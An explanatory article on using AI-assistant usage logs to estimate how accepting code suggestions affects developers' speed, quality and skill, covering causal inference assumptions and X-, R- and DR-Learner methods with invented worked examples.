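# Estimating the effect of accepting AI suggestions on human performance and skill from usage logs

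## What a usage log records and what a causal effect is

AI assistants for coding and writing offer suggestions, such as the next few lines of a program or a redrafted paragraph, which the user can accept or decline. The software usually keeps a usage log, which records each suggestion shown, what the user did with it, the context and often the result. An organisation with many users can build up a very large log, and may want to learn from it whether accepting suggestions makes people's work faster or better, and for which people. It may also want to know whether people who work with an assistant for months become worse at working without one, an effect researchers call deskilling.

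These are all questions about cause and effect, but a log records only what happened. When a developer accepts a suggestion, there is no record of how the same few minutes would have gone if she had rejected it. Statisticians have fairly exact terms for this missing half of the data, and a single record is enough to introduce them.

### One row of a log

The row below is invented, but each field has a counterpart in data that companies really hold.

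| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Developer 4127, 14 months at the company |
| Task | Python function to read dates from a customer file |
| Suggestion | Eleven lines of code, shown at 10:42 |
| Action | Accepted |
| Time taken | 9 minutes, from opening the task to a passing test |
| Later quality | One correction requested in code review |

Real logs often record less. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses data from GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant. The 2022 version of Copilot stored four things per event: a timestamp, the action, the prompt (the code sent to the language model) and the suggestion. The software inferred a rejection when the programmer kept typing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer industrial log of about 66,000 suggestions to 113 developers.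 Its fields include the preceding code, the editor version, the delay before the suggestion appeared, the share of the suggestion that the developer accepted and any changes made to it before the next suggestion. The main fields listed in the paper do not include task time or code quality.

So the last two lines of the invented row usually have to come from another system. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) joined Copilot records for 16,223 Microsoft engineers to their pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for merging into a project) and to a separate measure of hours spent in coding software.

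Even the "action" field depends on how the log's designers defined each action. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026), a study at JetBrains, which makes programming editors, counts a press of the tab key as an acceptance. Its cancellation rate includes presses of the escape key, mouse clicks and cursor movements, but not cases where the developer keeps typing. GitHub counts a click on its Copy button as an acceptance, but not copying the same text with Ctrl+C. Definitions also change over time. According to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), the command-line version of Copilot had always reported zero suggested lines until a change in July 2026. Accepted lines as a share of suggested lines would therefore jump at that date even if developers' behavior stayed the same.

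### Two outcomes, one of them missing

The treatment is acceptance, with D = 1 if the developer accepts the suggestion and D = 0 if she declines it. The outcome Y is the time the task takes, in minutes. Each row has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if she accepts and Y(0) if she declines, and the effect of accepting on that row is Y(1) − Y(0). For developer 4127, who accepted, Y(1) is 9 and Y(0) can never be observed.

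Another row from the same person does not by itself fill the gap, even if she declined a similar suggestion yesterday and took 13 minutes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of someone who had a headache yesterday without aspirin and lost one today after taking it. That person has not observed both outcomes, because the person yesterday and the person today are two separate units. The comparison works only if the headache would have persisted today without the pill. Similarly, a developer who wrote a date parser yesterday has had practice since, so her time yesterday may differ from the time she would have taken today without the suggestion.

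The notation also assumes that a person's outcomes do not depend on what other people accept, and that "accepting" means one definite thing. The first assumption fails if a colleague copies the function that 4127 accepted and finishes early. The second is doubtful and is discussed separately below.

Suppose, impossibly, that both outcomes were visible for four suggestions, the first of them being the row above.

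| Case | Developer | Choice | Minutes if accepted, Y(1) | Minutes if declined, Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | Accepted | 9 | 13 | −4 |
| 2 | New | Declined | 11 | 12 | −1 |
| 3 | Experienced | Accepted | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 4 | Experienced | Declined | 10 | 7 | +3 |

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean of the last column, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for an average. It is −1, so accepting every suggestion would save one minute per task on average compared with declining every suggestion. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is the same average over only the accepted cases, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1], which is −3. The two differ because these developers accepted suggestions where accepting helped most.

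Whether to estimate the ATT or the ATE depends on the decision. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026), which sets out these definitions for a new Windows feature, recommends the ATT when the people already treated resemble everyone who is ever likely to be treated, and the ATE for a policy that would apply to everyone. A company needs the ATT to learn what effect accepting suggestions has had for the developers who accepted them, but it needs something closer to the ATE if it is considering inserting suggestions automatically.

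Neither number reveals who gains and who loses. For that there is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X stands for recorded characteristics, such as tenure and programming language, and x for particular values of them. If tenure is the only characteristic, the CATE is −2.5 minutes for new developers and +0.5 for experienced ones. The X-Learner estimates CATEs using ordinary prediction models. A CATE is still an average. The +0.5 for experienced developers combines a case where accepting saved two minutes with one where it would have added three.

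### When the visible half is enough

The analyst sees only one outcome per case: 9, 12, 6 and 7 minutes. The accepted cases average 7.5 minutes and the declined ones 9.5, a difference of −2, which is neither the ATE nor the ATT. Splitting the cases by tenure does not fix this. Among experienced developers, acceptance appears to save a minute (6 against 7), but on average it adds half a minute.

What would have made the split work is unconfoundedness, the assumption that among cases alike in X, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

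Y(0), Y(1) ⊥ D | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". For new developers doing similar Python tasks, the assumption requires that the tasks where they accepted a suggestion and the tasks where they declined one would have taken equally long on average if they had accepted every time, and also if they had declined every time. A confounder, something that affects both the choice and the outcome, breaks the assumption unless X captures it. If developers decline suggestions when the task is unusual, and unusual tasks take longer, task difficulty is a confounder.

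The textbook uses a simulation to show how misleading this comparison can be. A "perfect doctor" knows the treatment's effect on each of 500 patients and treats only those it does not harm. The treatment lowers the health score by about 0.5 on average, yet the treated patients end up 2.17 points ahead of the untreated. When a second doctor assigns treatment by coin flip, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average effect. Developers who accept suggestions because they look right are selecting in a similar way, though they know less about the effects than the perfect doctor does.

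Logs probably miss important confounders. Jiang and colleagues regard the match between a suggestion and what the developer intends to write as the most critical factor in acceptance, but a log cannot record that match when the suggestion appears. The programmer's state of mind is missing too. Mozannar and colleagues used sessions in which 21 programmers had afterwards labelled what they were doing at each moment, such as checking a suggestion or thinking about new code. A model that predicted acceptance from the log alone was right 61.9% of the time, and adding the labels raised that to 83.6%. A state that changes acceptance this much could easily affect how fast the work goes. No test on the log can settle whether unconfoundedness holds, because the test would need the missing outcomes.

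Analysts can check the second condition, overlap. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics, e(x) = P(D = 1 | X = x). If new developers accept 40 of every 100 Python suggestions of this kind, the row for developer 4127 has a score of 0.4. Overlap requires the score to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of case, so that both acceptance and refusal are possible. If new developers accepted every such suggestion, the log would contain no declined ones to compare with hers, and any estimate for her would be an extrapolation.

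Overlap varies a good deal between logs. Jiang and colleagues' model predicted acceptance correctly 92.2% of the time on a balanced dataset, relying most on the editor version and the developer's own recent acceptance rate. Accuracy that high suggests that many rows have scores near 0 or 1. Mozannar and colleagues' best model was correct 81.1% of the time on Copilot data from programmers it had not seen before, but always predicting "reject" would have been nearly as accurate because developers accepted only about a fifth of suggestions.

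Each field that an analyst adds to X makes unconfoundedness a little more plausible, but a field that predicts acceptance well also pushes propensity scores towards 0 or 1. Young and Dillon drop cases whose scores are too close to either extreme. The estimate then describes only the remaining cases, which may not represent the people the organisation wanted to learn about.

### Having the tool, seeing a suggestion, accepting it

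So far the treatment has been acceptance, because logs record that choice most directly. Acceptance is also a popular metric. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, reports that surveys generally find that developers who accept more suggestions feel more productive. But at least two other treatments matter to anyone deciding about an assistant: having the tool, and being shown a particular suggestion. Their effects can differ in sign from the effect of accepting.

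Suppose a developer does a long run of identical tasks, so nothing about the task influences whether she accepts a suggestion. Each task takes 10 minutes without the tool. With the tool, a task takes 11 minutes if she reads the suggestion and rejects it, because reading takes a minute, and 8 minutes if she accepts it. The log contains the 11-minute and 8-minute times, and by the obvious comparison, accepting saves 3 minutes.

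That figure is correct for the choice between accepting and rejecting a suggestion that is already on the screen. It is wrong as a measure of what the tool is worth, because a developer without the tool does not spend a minute reading something she then rejects. Against the 10-minute baseline, acceptance saves 2 minutes and rejection costs 1. At an acceptance rate of 30%, the average effect of the tool is

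0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × (+1) = +0.1 minutes.

Over 1,000 suggestions, a manager who multiplies 300 acceptances by 3 minutes would report 900 minutes saved. The team has in fact lost 100.

Mozannar and colleagues derive the general break-even point. Showing a suggestion costs checking time, plus any time spent waiting for it, and then either editing time after acceptance or writing time after rejection. The suggestion is worth showing only if the probability of acceptance exceeds

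p* = (checking + waiting) ÷ (writing after rejection − editing after acceptance).

In the example, checking takes 1 minute, waiting none, writing 10 and editing 7, so p* is 1 ÷ (10 − 7), or one third. Real acceptance rates are close to that. At JetBrains, de Moor and colleagues report that developers accept 31% of the completions they see. An acceptance rate alone therefore cannot establish whether a tool saves time. Nor does this comparison show that such tools waste time, since the minutes in the example are invented and a rejected suggestion may still give the developer a useful idea. The times in the formula are also hard to recover from a log. When Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict checking time from the Copilot data, their best model explained 13% of its variation, little better than guessing the median every time.

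Having the tool is also different from being shown a suggestion, although the example treats them alike. If the assistant is switched on but shows nothing, the developer may wait for a suggestion, which she would not do without the tool. She may also write comments to steer the assistant, or take on tasks she would otherwise have avoided.

Each treatment needs its own comparison. To study the effect of showing suggestions, a company can randomise which ones appear. JetBrains did this with a filter that hides suggestions developers seem likely to reject. Among Java programmers, de Moor and colleagues found that the acceptance rate rose by 46.5%, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 9.6%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The acceptance rate can rise simply because developers see fewer poor suggestions.

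Studying the effect of access requires some people to work without the tool, which has become difficult to arrange. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote in February that its new experiment on developers gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more of them were declining to take part rather than work without AI. METR expects this to bias its estimate of the speed-up downwards, and thinks AI tools probably speed developers up more in early 2026 than they did before. At Microsoft, Heilman and colleagues argue that taking an established tool away from people measures the harm of losing it rather than the benefit of having it.

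Their own study uses yet another treatment, the intensity of use. They compare each engineer's heavy Copilot weeks with the same engineer's weeks of no use, and find 40.5% more completed pull requests in the heavy weeks, holding hours of coding and web browsing equal. If Copilot lets an engineer finish the same work in less time, this comparison leaves out that part of the benefit. They therefore describe their result as an effect on efficiency rather than a total effect. The result is also not directly comparable to a saving per accepted suggestion.

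### What "accepted" covers

When a developer accepts an eleven-line suggestion, the log records the same entry whether she read every line first, accepted them all unread, or kept two and rewrote the other nine.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gives the best picture of how much a usage log leaves out. Twenty-one programmers did a coding task with Copilot, then watched a recording of their screen and labelled each stretch between logged events. In 61 stretches they had put off thinking about a suggestion, often accepting it so they could look at it later, either because code is easier to read with its normal colouring or because the suggestion made sense only once the next lines arrived. Programmers later edited 53% of the accepted suggestions they had put off checking, against 18% of those they had checked first. For suggestions accepted before checking,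 the timestamps also understate the time programmers spent on them, because the average time on screen was 3.25 seconds but rises to 15.21 seconds when the later checking is included.

This is a problem for the assumption that the treatment has only one version. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) discusses the same difficulty with "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who continue for three months and mothers who stop sooner. We can still define the average effect of starting, but the estimate applies only to settings with the same mix of versions.

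For an AI assistant, the mix of checked and unread acceptances can easily shift. Suppose that accepting a suggestion after checking it saves 3 minutes, while accepting it unread adds 4 minutes because of the repairs. If developers check 80% of what they accept, acceptance saves 1.6 minutes on average. If they grow more trusting and check only half, acceptance adds half a minute on average, even though the effect of each kind of acceptance is unchanged. The versions can also be a source of confounding, because people who check carefully may differ from those who do not in ways that also affect their speed. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) links this possibility to recent work on hidden versions of treatment.

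A log that stores later changes, like the one Jiang and colleagues used, can separate suggestions that developers kept from those they rewrote. Mozannar and colleagues suggest counting only accepted code that survives for some period, such as ten minutes. It is harder to tell whether anyone read the code. What counts as acceptance is even less clear with newer coding agents, which edit files directly. GitHub leaves agent edits out of its count of suggested lines but includes them in its count of added lines, so dividing added lines by suggested lines does not give an acceptance rate.

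### Performance with the assistant and without it

The nine minutes and the one correction describe assisted performance, which is how good the work is when the AI is available. Most logs contain no measure of unassisted performance, which is how good the work is when the AI is not available. GitHub, for example, lists adoption, engagement, acceptance rate, lines of code and the progress of pull requests as the categories of its Copilot metrics. Some measures are crude even for assisted work. *Evolving with AI* (2026), an analysis of developer logs over time, used the number of typed characters as its proxy for productivity.

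Performance with the tool and performance without it can move in opposite directions. The developer in the earlier example needs 8 minutes when she accepts a suggestion and 10 without the tool. A year later, she might need 7 minutes with a suggestion and 13 without the tool. The log would show her getting faster. An experiment that took the tool away would show that it now saves her 6 minutes instead of 2, mostly because she has become slower without it. If she had instead learned from the suggestions, she might need 7 minutes with one and 8 without the tool, and the log of her accepted suggestions would look the same.

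Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes this limit of usage logs by separating immediate output from unassisted capability. Researchers measure unassisted capability with the tool removed, including how well it lasts and whether it transfers to new problems. The following table, adapted from Fan's, compares deployment telemetry (the records that software collects automatically in ordinary use) with controlled studies of learning.

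| | Deployment telemetry | Controlled learning studies |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Mostly skilled workers using abilities they already have | Mostly students and novices |
| Scale | Millions of conversations | Tens of participants to about 1,000 |
| Observed | Tasks, rough labels for the style of use, immediate output | Change in unassisted capability |
| Not observed | Change in unassisted capability; who is learning what | Use across a population; long-run behaviour in the field |
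| Can support | Descriptions of how people use existing expertise | Causal effects of an assigned form of help, in specific settings |

Fan also distinguishes the form of help a system is set up to give from the share of the thinking that the person does. Someone can use hints passively or test every line of a complete answer. The log records that developer 4127 was given an inline code suggestion, but not whether she planned the function herself or could have written it. Labels for the style of use, such as "delegating" or "learning", are at best noisy signs of how much of the thinking a person did.

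Fan argues that existing measurement cannot determine whether AI is eroding skill across the population, not that such erosion is happening. General-purpose assistants have no built-in measure of users' ability, but this gap is not inherent in log data. Fan points to an adaptive-learning platform and a competitive-programming site where tests or ratings are part of the service, so some measure of ability is recorded alongside activity.

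The periods in a workplace log with no recorded use of the assistant may not show how people would have done the same work without it. In the Microsoft data, 32.5% of engineer-weeks have no recorded Copilot use. The engineers either chose not to use Copilot in those weeks or happened not to, and their work may have been of a different kind. They may also have had help from AI that was not recorded. The data leave out Copilot's command-line version, and Heilman and colleagues excluded engineers with no Copilot use in the whole 43 weeks partly because those engineers had probably been using a different AI assistant.

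## How the X-Learner estimates who gains and who loses

If unconfoundedness and overlap hold, the CATE, τ(x), equals the difference between two averages that a log does contain:

τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x)

μ₁(x) is the average outcome of accepted cases with characteristics x, and μ₀(x) is the average outcome of rejected cases with the same characteristics. Predicting an average outcome from recorded characteristics is routine work for a random forest, a neural network or a linear regression. A meta-learner is a recipe that builds a CATE estimate out of ordinary prediction models like these, which statisticians call base learners.

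There is more than one method for estimating the effect because the difference between two good predictions can be a poor estimate. A model that predicts quality scores to within three points may be adequate for predicting scores, but subtracting one such model's prediction from another's is nearly useless if accepting a suggestion changes the score by one point.

### One model or two

The S-Learner ("S" for single) fits one model to all the cases, with acceptance as one more input next to tenure, language and so on. It then predicts each case's outcome twice, with acceptance switched on and off, and takes the difference. With a hat marking an estimate:

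τ̂(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0)

The T-Learner ("T" for two) fits one model to the accepted cases and a separate one to the rejected cases, and subtracts:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

In *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2019) named these two methods and introduced the X-Learner as an alternative.

The S-Learner's base learner may hardly use the treatment variable. Künzel and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 501 people on whether a doorstep conversation reduces prejudice against transgender people. The experiment had found an average effect of 0.22 on a tolerance scale (standard error 0.072). An S-Learner built on random forests gave a much lower average, and almost none of its individual estimates differed significantly from zero. People's earlier survey answers predicted their later answers so well that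 the trees rarely split on whether the conversation took place. Usage logs probably carry the same risk, since task size and a developer's past speed are likely to predict the outcome better than accepting one suggestion does.

The T-Learner always takes the treatment into account, but one of its two models may have very little data. *Educational Effects in Mathematics* (2024) applies the T-Learner to university students who could get face-to-face help with a calculus course. Only 91 students used the help and 1,298 did not, so the model for users was trained on about 7% of the students.

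An invented log shows what can go wrong. The outcome is a quality score out of 100. At each of three experience levels, developers rejected 100 suggestions and accepted one. Accepting adds 5 points for everyone, and the scores have no noise.

| Experience | Score of each of the 100 rejected cases | Score of the one accepted case | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Intermediate | 80 | 85 | 5 |
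| Experienced | 70 | 75 | 5 |

With 100 rejected cases per level, the analyst can safely model each level separately, so μ̂₀ is 60, 80 and 70. The accepted group has only three rows. Separate estimates there would each depend on a single row, so a careful analyst fits a constant of 75, the mean of 65, 85 and 75.

The T-Learner then estimates the effect as 75 − 60 = 15 for new developers, 75 − 80 = −5 for intermediate ones and 75 − 70 = 5 for experienced ones. These estimates differ only because the baseline scores differ, and a higher baseline gives a lower estimate. A manager who took the differences as real would conclude that new developers gain a great deal and that intermediate developers should stop accepting suggestions. The sign is wrong for a third of the cases, even though each model was a sensible choice for its own data.

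The S-Learner's estimate here depends on its base learner. A linear regression with a value for each level and one common shift for acceptance estimates an effect of exactly 5. A decision tree that must keep at least ten cases in every branch cannot separate the three acceptances from the rest, so it estimates an effect of 0.

### The X-Learner step by step

The X-Learner starts with the same two models as the T-Learner but uses them differently.

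1. Fit μ̂₀ to the rejected cases and μ̂₁ to the accepted cases.
2. Impute an effect for every case, using the model from the other group. For an accepted case this is the actual outcome minus the predicted outcome under rejection, D̃₁ = Y − μ̂₀(X). For a rejected case it is the predicted outcome under acceptance minus the actual outcome, D̃₀ = μ̂₁(X) − Y. (The tilde keeps these apart from D, the acceptance itself.)
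3. Model the imputed effects. Regressing D̃₁ on X among the accepted cases gives τ̂₁(x), and regressing D̃₀ on X among the rejected cases gives τ̂₀(x).
4. Combine the two estimates with a weight g(x) between 0 and 1:

τ̂(x) = g(x) τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x)) τ̂₁(x)

In the example, the imputed effects for the three accepted cases are 65 − 60, 85 − 80 and 75 − 70. All are 5, so a constant fits them perfectly and τ̂₁ is 5 at every level. The imputed effects for the rejected cases use the poor constant model and come out at 15, −5 and 5, which repeats the T-Learner's mistake.

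The usual choice for g is the estimated propensity score, which here is 1 in 101, or about 0.0099, at every level. For new developers the final estimate is 0.0099 × 15 + 0.9901 × 5, or about 5.1.

| Experience | τ̂₁, from accepted cases | τ̂₀, from rejected cases | T-Learner | X-Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 5 | 15 | 15 | 5.1 |
| Intermediate | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4.9 |
| Experienced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

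τ̂₁ gets 99% of the weight even though it comes from only three rows, because it compares those real acceptances with a baseline estimated from 300 rejections. τ̂₀ comes from 300 rows, but it gets only 1% because it compares those real rejections with a guess based on three acceptances.

Based on their experience, Künzel and colleagues recommend using the propensity score as the weight g, and they suggest setting g to 0 or 1 when one group is tiny. The weight can also differ between people. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that in a customer service experiment at Alibaba, the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier customer ratings used the AI tool 39.3% of the time, and the fifth with the highest ratings used it 18.3% of the time. With those rates as propensity scores, an X-Learner would give τ̂₀ a weight of 0.39 for the lowest-rated agents and 0.18 for the highest-rated.

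The example favors the X-Learner because the true effect is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that the three accepted cases had all scored 75. The true effects would be 15, −5 and 5, and the T-Learner would get all three right. The imputed effects in the accepted group would also be correct, but an analyst who fits only a constant to three rows would average them to 5. The X-Learner would again report 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0, and would miss the intermediate developers who lose. Its advantage therefore depends on the assumption that effects vary more simply than baseline scores do. This assumption is often reasonable, but a company looking for the people who lose from accepting suggestions should know that it is relying on it.

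### Why the method suits rare acceptance

*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, describes the favourable case for the X-Learner as one where the baseline is complicated, the effect is simple and few units get the treatment. The X-Learner can then learn the baseline from the plentiful untreated data, so the scarce treated data are needed only to estimate the effect.

Künzel and colleagues prove a version of this for effects that are linear in the recorded characteristics. Let m be the number of rejections and n the number of acceptances, and let a (at most 1) measure how quickly extra data improve the outcome models. Leaving out constants, the expected squared error shrinks like this:

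- T-Learner: m⁻ᵃ + n⁻ᵃ
- X-Learner with g = 0: m⁻ᵃ + n⁻¹

The best possible rate for a fairly smooth but otherwise unknown function of one characteristic is a = 2/3. At that rate, with a million rejections and a thousand acceptances, the T-Learner's error is of order 0.0101 and the X-Learner's is of order 0.0011, about nine times smaller. If nothing is known about the shape of the effect, this advantage disappears and both methods have the same rate.

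Estimating the baseline for acceptance from work done before the assistant arrived would be a mistake, although the textbook points out that companies often have plenty of pre-treatment data and that it can help with the baseline in general. That work shows how a task goes without the tool, but μ₀ has to describe a task where the developer read a suggestion and rejected it. In the earlier example, the task took 10 minutes without the tool and 11 minutes when the developer read and rejected a suggestion.

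Programmers accept code completions fairly often. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites acceptance rates of about 30% and 33%, close to the rate at JetBrains. With hundreds of thousands of rows, a third of them accepted, and a handful of recorded characteristics, the choice of learner may make little difference. Künzel and colleagues found that the S-, T- and X-Learners gave similar results in a voting experiment that sent 38,218 people a letter promising to publicise their turnout and left 191,243 as controls. The correlation between the S- and T-Learner estimates was 0.99. When they built a simulation from the same data with smaller samples, the X-Learner did best.

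So the X-Learner is most useful for narrow questions, such as the effect on senior developers who reject nearly every suggestion when working in a language where the assistant is weak. A company may well want to know about these developers most.

### What the original simulations found

Nobody can check a CATE estimate against the truth in real data, so Künzel and colleagues built six artificial datasets where they knew every effect. They ran each learner 30 times per dataset, with random forests and BART (Bayesian additive regression trees, which also combine many trees) as base learners.

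| Simulated data | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% treated; complicated baseline in 20 characteristics; effect depends on one of them | X-Learner much better than the others |
| Half treated; outcomes with and without treatment follow unrelated linear functions | T-Learner does very well; X-Learner often beats it |
| The same, with non-linear functions | As above |
| Half treated; no effect; linear baseline | S-Learner best, then X-Learner |
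| Half treated; no effect; baseline differs between regions | S-Learner best, then X-Learner |
| No effect; a recorded characteristic influences treatment and outcome | X-Learner usually behind the S-Learner, well ahead of the T-Learner |

The S-Learner does best when the treatment has no effect, because it tends to leave the treatment out of its model, which is correct in that case. The choice of base learner also mattered a good deal. BART did better than random forests when one linear pattern held throughout the data, and worse when the pattern changed between regions of the data.

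Künzel and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere but that the X-Learner was never the worst. As a rule of thumb, they recommend using it unless there is strong reason to think the effect is mostly zero. That exception could apply to AI suggestions, since accepting a three-word completion may make no measurable difference to a task.

Later comparisons support the first half of that conclusion more than the rule of thumb. *SURVHTE-BENCH* (Noroozizadeh, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 variants of CATE estimators on 40 artificial datasets, some with only 5% of cases treated. The outcome was the time until an event, and some records stopped before the event happened. The same thing happens to task times in a usage log when a developer abandons a task or the log ends before the task is finished. No method dominated, and the ranking depended on which assumptions held and how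 many records were cut short.

### The R-Learner

The X-Learner uses the propensity score only at the end, as a weight. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, build it into the estimate from the start. Their R-Learner needs the propensity score e(x) and one outcome model, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], which averages over accepted and rejected cases together. Under unconfoundedness,

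Y − m(X) = (D − e(X)) τ(X) + noise.

The left side is how far the outcome departs from what the recorded characteristics predict. D − e(X) is how far the choice departs from its prediction. The effect τ(X) links the two. The R-Learner looks for the function τ that makes this equation fit best, by minimising the R-loss:

average of [ (Y − m̂(X)) − (D − ê(X)) τ(X) ]²

plus a penalty on complicated functions.

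In the three-level example, the average score across the 101 new-developer cases is about 60.05. The accepted case's score is 4.95 above that average, and its acceptance value of 1 is 0.99 above the expected value of 0.01. Dividing 4.95 by 0.99 gives 5.

*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) writes the same method as a weighted regression in which each case has the target (Y − m̂(X)) / (D − ê(X)) and the weight (D − ê(X))². In the example, the one accepted case at each level has a weight of 0.98, and the 100 rejected cases together have about 0.0098. The accepted case therefore has 99% of the total weight, the same share the X-Learner gives to τ̂₁. This agrees with Nie and Wager's remark that the two methods are roughly equivalent when one group is far larger than the other.

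Their results differ more when the groups are closer in size and the recorded characteristics influence both choice and outcome. Nie and Wager use data from an experiment on phone calls urging people to vote, in which the chance of a call varied by state and by how close the election was. Comparing people assigned a call with everyone else suggests that calls raise turnout by 4 percentage points. An analysis that accounts for the varying chances finds an effect of less than 1 point, if any. In their simulations where characteristics influenced both treatment and outcome and the treatment effect was simple, the R-Learner did especially well. In a simulated randomised trial, all the methods did reasonably well. When the outcomes with and without treatment were unrelated, the T-Learner did best.

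In theory, the X-Learner is also much more sensitive than the R-Learner to small errors in its first-stage models. If μ̂₁ is one point too high everywhere and μ̂₀ is one point too low, every effect the X-Learner imputes is one point too high, in both groups, and so is its final estimate. Nie and Wager prove, for one family of base learners (penalised kernel regression), that if the errors in m̂ and ê shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is now the total number of cases, the R-Learner's error bound for the effect is the same as if both functions were known exactly. They call this the quasi-oracle property and show that the X-Learner lacks it.

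### The DR-Learner

The DR-Learner takes the T-Learner's estimate and corrects it using each case's prediction error. Kennedy (2020), in *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, defines a pseudo-outcome for every case:

φ̂ = μ̂₁(X) − μ̂₀(X) + [ (D − ê(X)) / ( ê(X)(1 − ê(X)) ) ] × (Y − μ̂_D(X))

μ̂_D is the model for the group the case belongs to. Regressing φ̂ on X then gives the CATE.

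With the poor constant model μ̂₁ = 75, the prediction error is zero for each of the new developers' 100 rejected cases, so the pseudo-outcome is the T-Learner's estimate of 15. The one accepted case scored 65 against a prediction of 75, an error of −10. The formula multiplies this error by 101, because only one case in 101 is an acceptance, and the pseudo-outcome is −1,010 + 15 = −995. The average over all 101 cases is (100 × 15 − 995) ÷ 101, which is exactly 5. The same calculation gives 5 at the other two levels.

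The estimate is right even though the outcome model was badly wrong, because the propensity score was right. If μ̂₁ had been correct instead, the prediction errors would have been zero and a wrong propensity score would not have affected the estimate. This makes the estimator doubly robust, although *Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2020) claims the property only for the average effect. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. With μ̂₁ = 75 and an estimated propensity score of 1 in 50, the estimate for new developers is about 10.

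Kennedy's main result bounds the DR-Learner's error in estimating CATEs. Up to constants, its squared error exceeds that of an ideal method with access to both potential outcomes by at most the propensity model's squared error times the outcome models' squared error. The excess is therefore very small when both of these errors are moderately small. In simulations with a jagged baseline and a true effect of zero, the T-Learner had the largest error, followed by the X-Learner and then the DR-Learner.

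A single row with a value of −995 can swing the estimate for its group, and with real, noisy scores it will. Relying on weights alone, without outcome models, would be worse, since the accepted case would then have a pseudo-outcome of 65 × 101 = 6,565. The X-Learner avoids this problem because it never divides by the propensity score. The methods may still be similarly accurate when few units get the treatment. In the textbook's example of this kind, where the effect is constant, the R- and DR-Learners do about as well as the X-Learner.

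### Cross-fitting

All these methods use one set of models to prepare the data for another, which causes a problem when a flexible model partly memorises the rows it learned from. If μ̂₁ reproduces every accepted score exactly, then Y − μ̂₁(X) is zero for every accepted case. The DR-Learner then makes no correction for those cases, even though a model that has memorised its data most needs correcting.

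Cross-fitting avoids this by never using a model to make predictions for the rows it was trained on. Nie and Wager typically split the data into five or ten equal parts. The analyst sets one part aside, fits the outcome and propensity models on the others, and uses them to make predictions for the part set aside. After repeating this for each part, the analyst has predictions for every row and can fit the effect model to the full data set. Kennedy also trains the propensity and outcome models on separate samples, which is how he gets a simple product of errors.

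In a usage log, it makes sense to keep all of a developer's rows in the same part. Otherwise a model may be fitted to some of a developer's rows and then used to predict the others, so the parts aren't really separate. Cross-fitting also leaves less data for fitting each model. With three acceptances, leaving out the one that scored 65 moves the constant for the accepted group from 75 to 80.

### Judging an estimate when no effect is visible

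An analyst can check a CATE model only indirectly, because it predicts the difference between the outcomes with and without accepting a suggestion, and each row records only one of those outcomes. With an ordinary prediction model, the analyst can compare predictions directly with held-out outcomes.

One of them is to compare models by their R-loss on fresh data. Since the phone calls had no detectable effect on turnout, Nie and Wager could add an artificial effect of known size to the voting data and see whether the R-loss picked the better model. It narrowly picked the right one, the lasso (a penalised linear regression). The lasso's loss on fresh data was 0.1781, compared with 0.1783 for boosted trees, even though the boosted trees' true squared error was 2.6 times as large. Most of the loss is noise in the outcome that no effect model can remove, so models with nearly equal losses can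 differ greatly in accuracy.

Another check estimates effects for groups instead of individuals. Imai (2026), in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, sorts people by their predicted effect, splits them into, say, five groups, and estimates the average effect in each group from data the model has not used. If the model is any good, these averages should differ and should rise from the group with the lowest predicted effect to the group with the highest. Imai gives a statistical test for each of these two patterns.

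The test results can depend on which algorithm estimates the effects. Imai applied the tests to a job training experiment with 722 people, using cross-fitting. With a causal forest (a random forest adapted to estimate effects), the test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the effect was the same in all five groups. With BART, the p-value was 0.80, so there was no sign of any difference. A company that used only one of these algorithms would have been confident in whichever conclusion it produced.

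Estimates for the people who gain most can also be too high, because the analyst tries many cutoffs and keeps the most impressive result. In Imai's simulations, confidence bounds that ignored this search were correct only 70% to 87% of the time, while bounds designed to hold for all cutoffs at once were correct about 95% of the time. In a prostate cancer trial of 252 patients, the average effect of oestrogen on survival was close to zero. A causal forest identified 19% of patients with an estimated gain of 27 months, but the lower bound that allowed for the search was 4.5 months.

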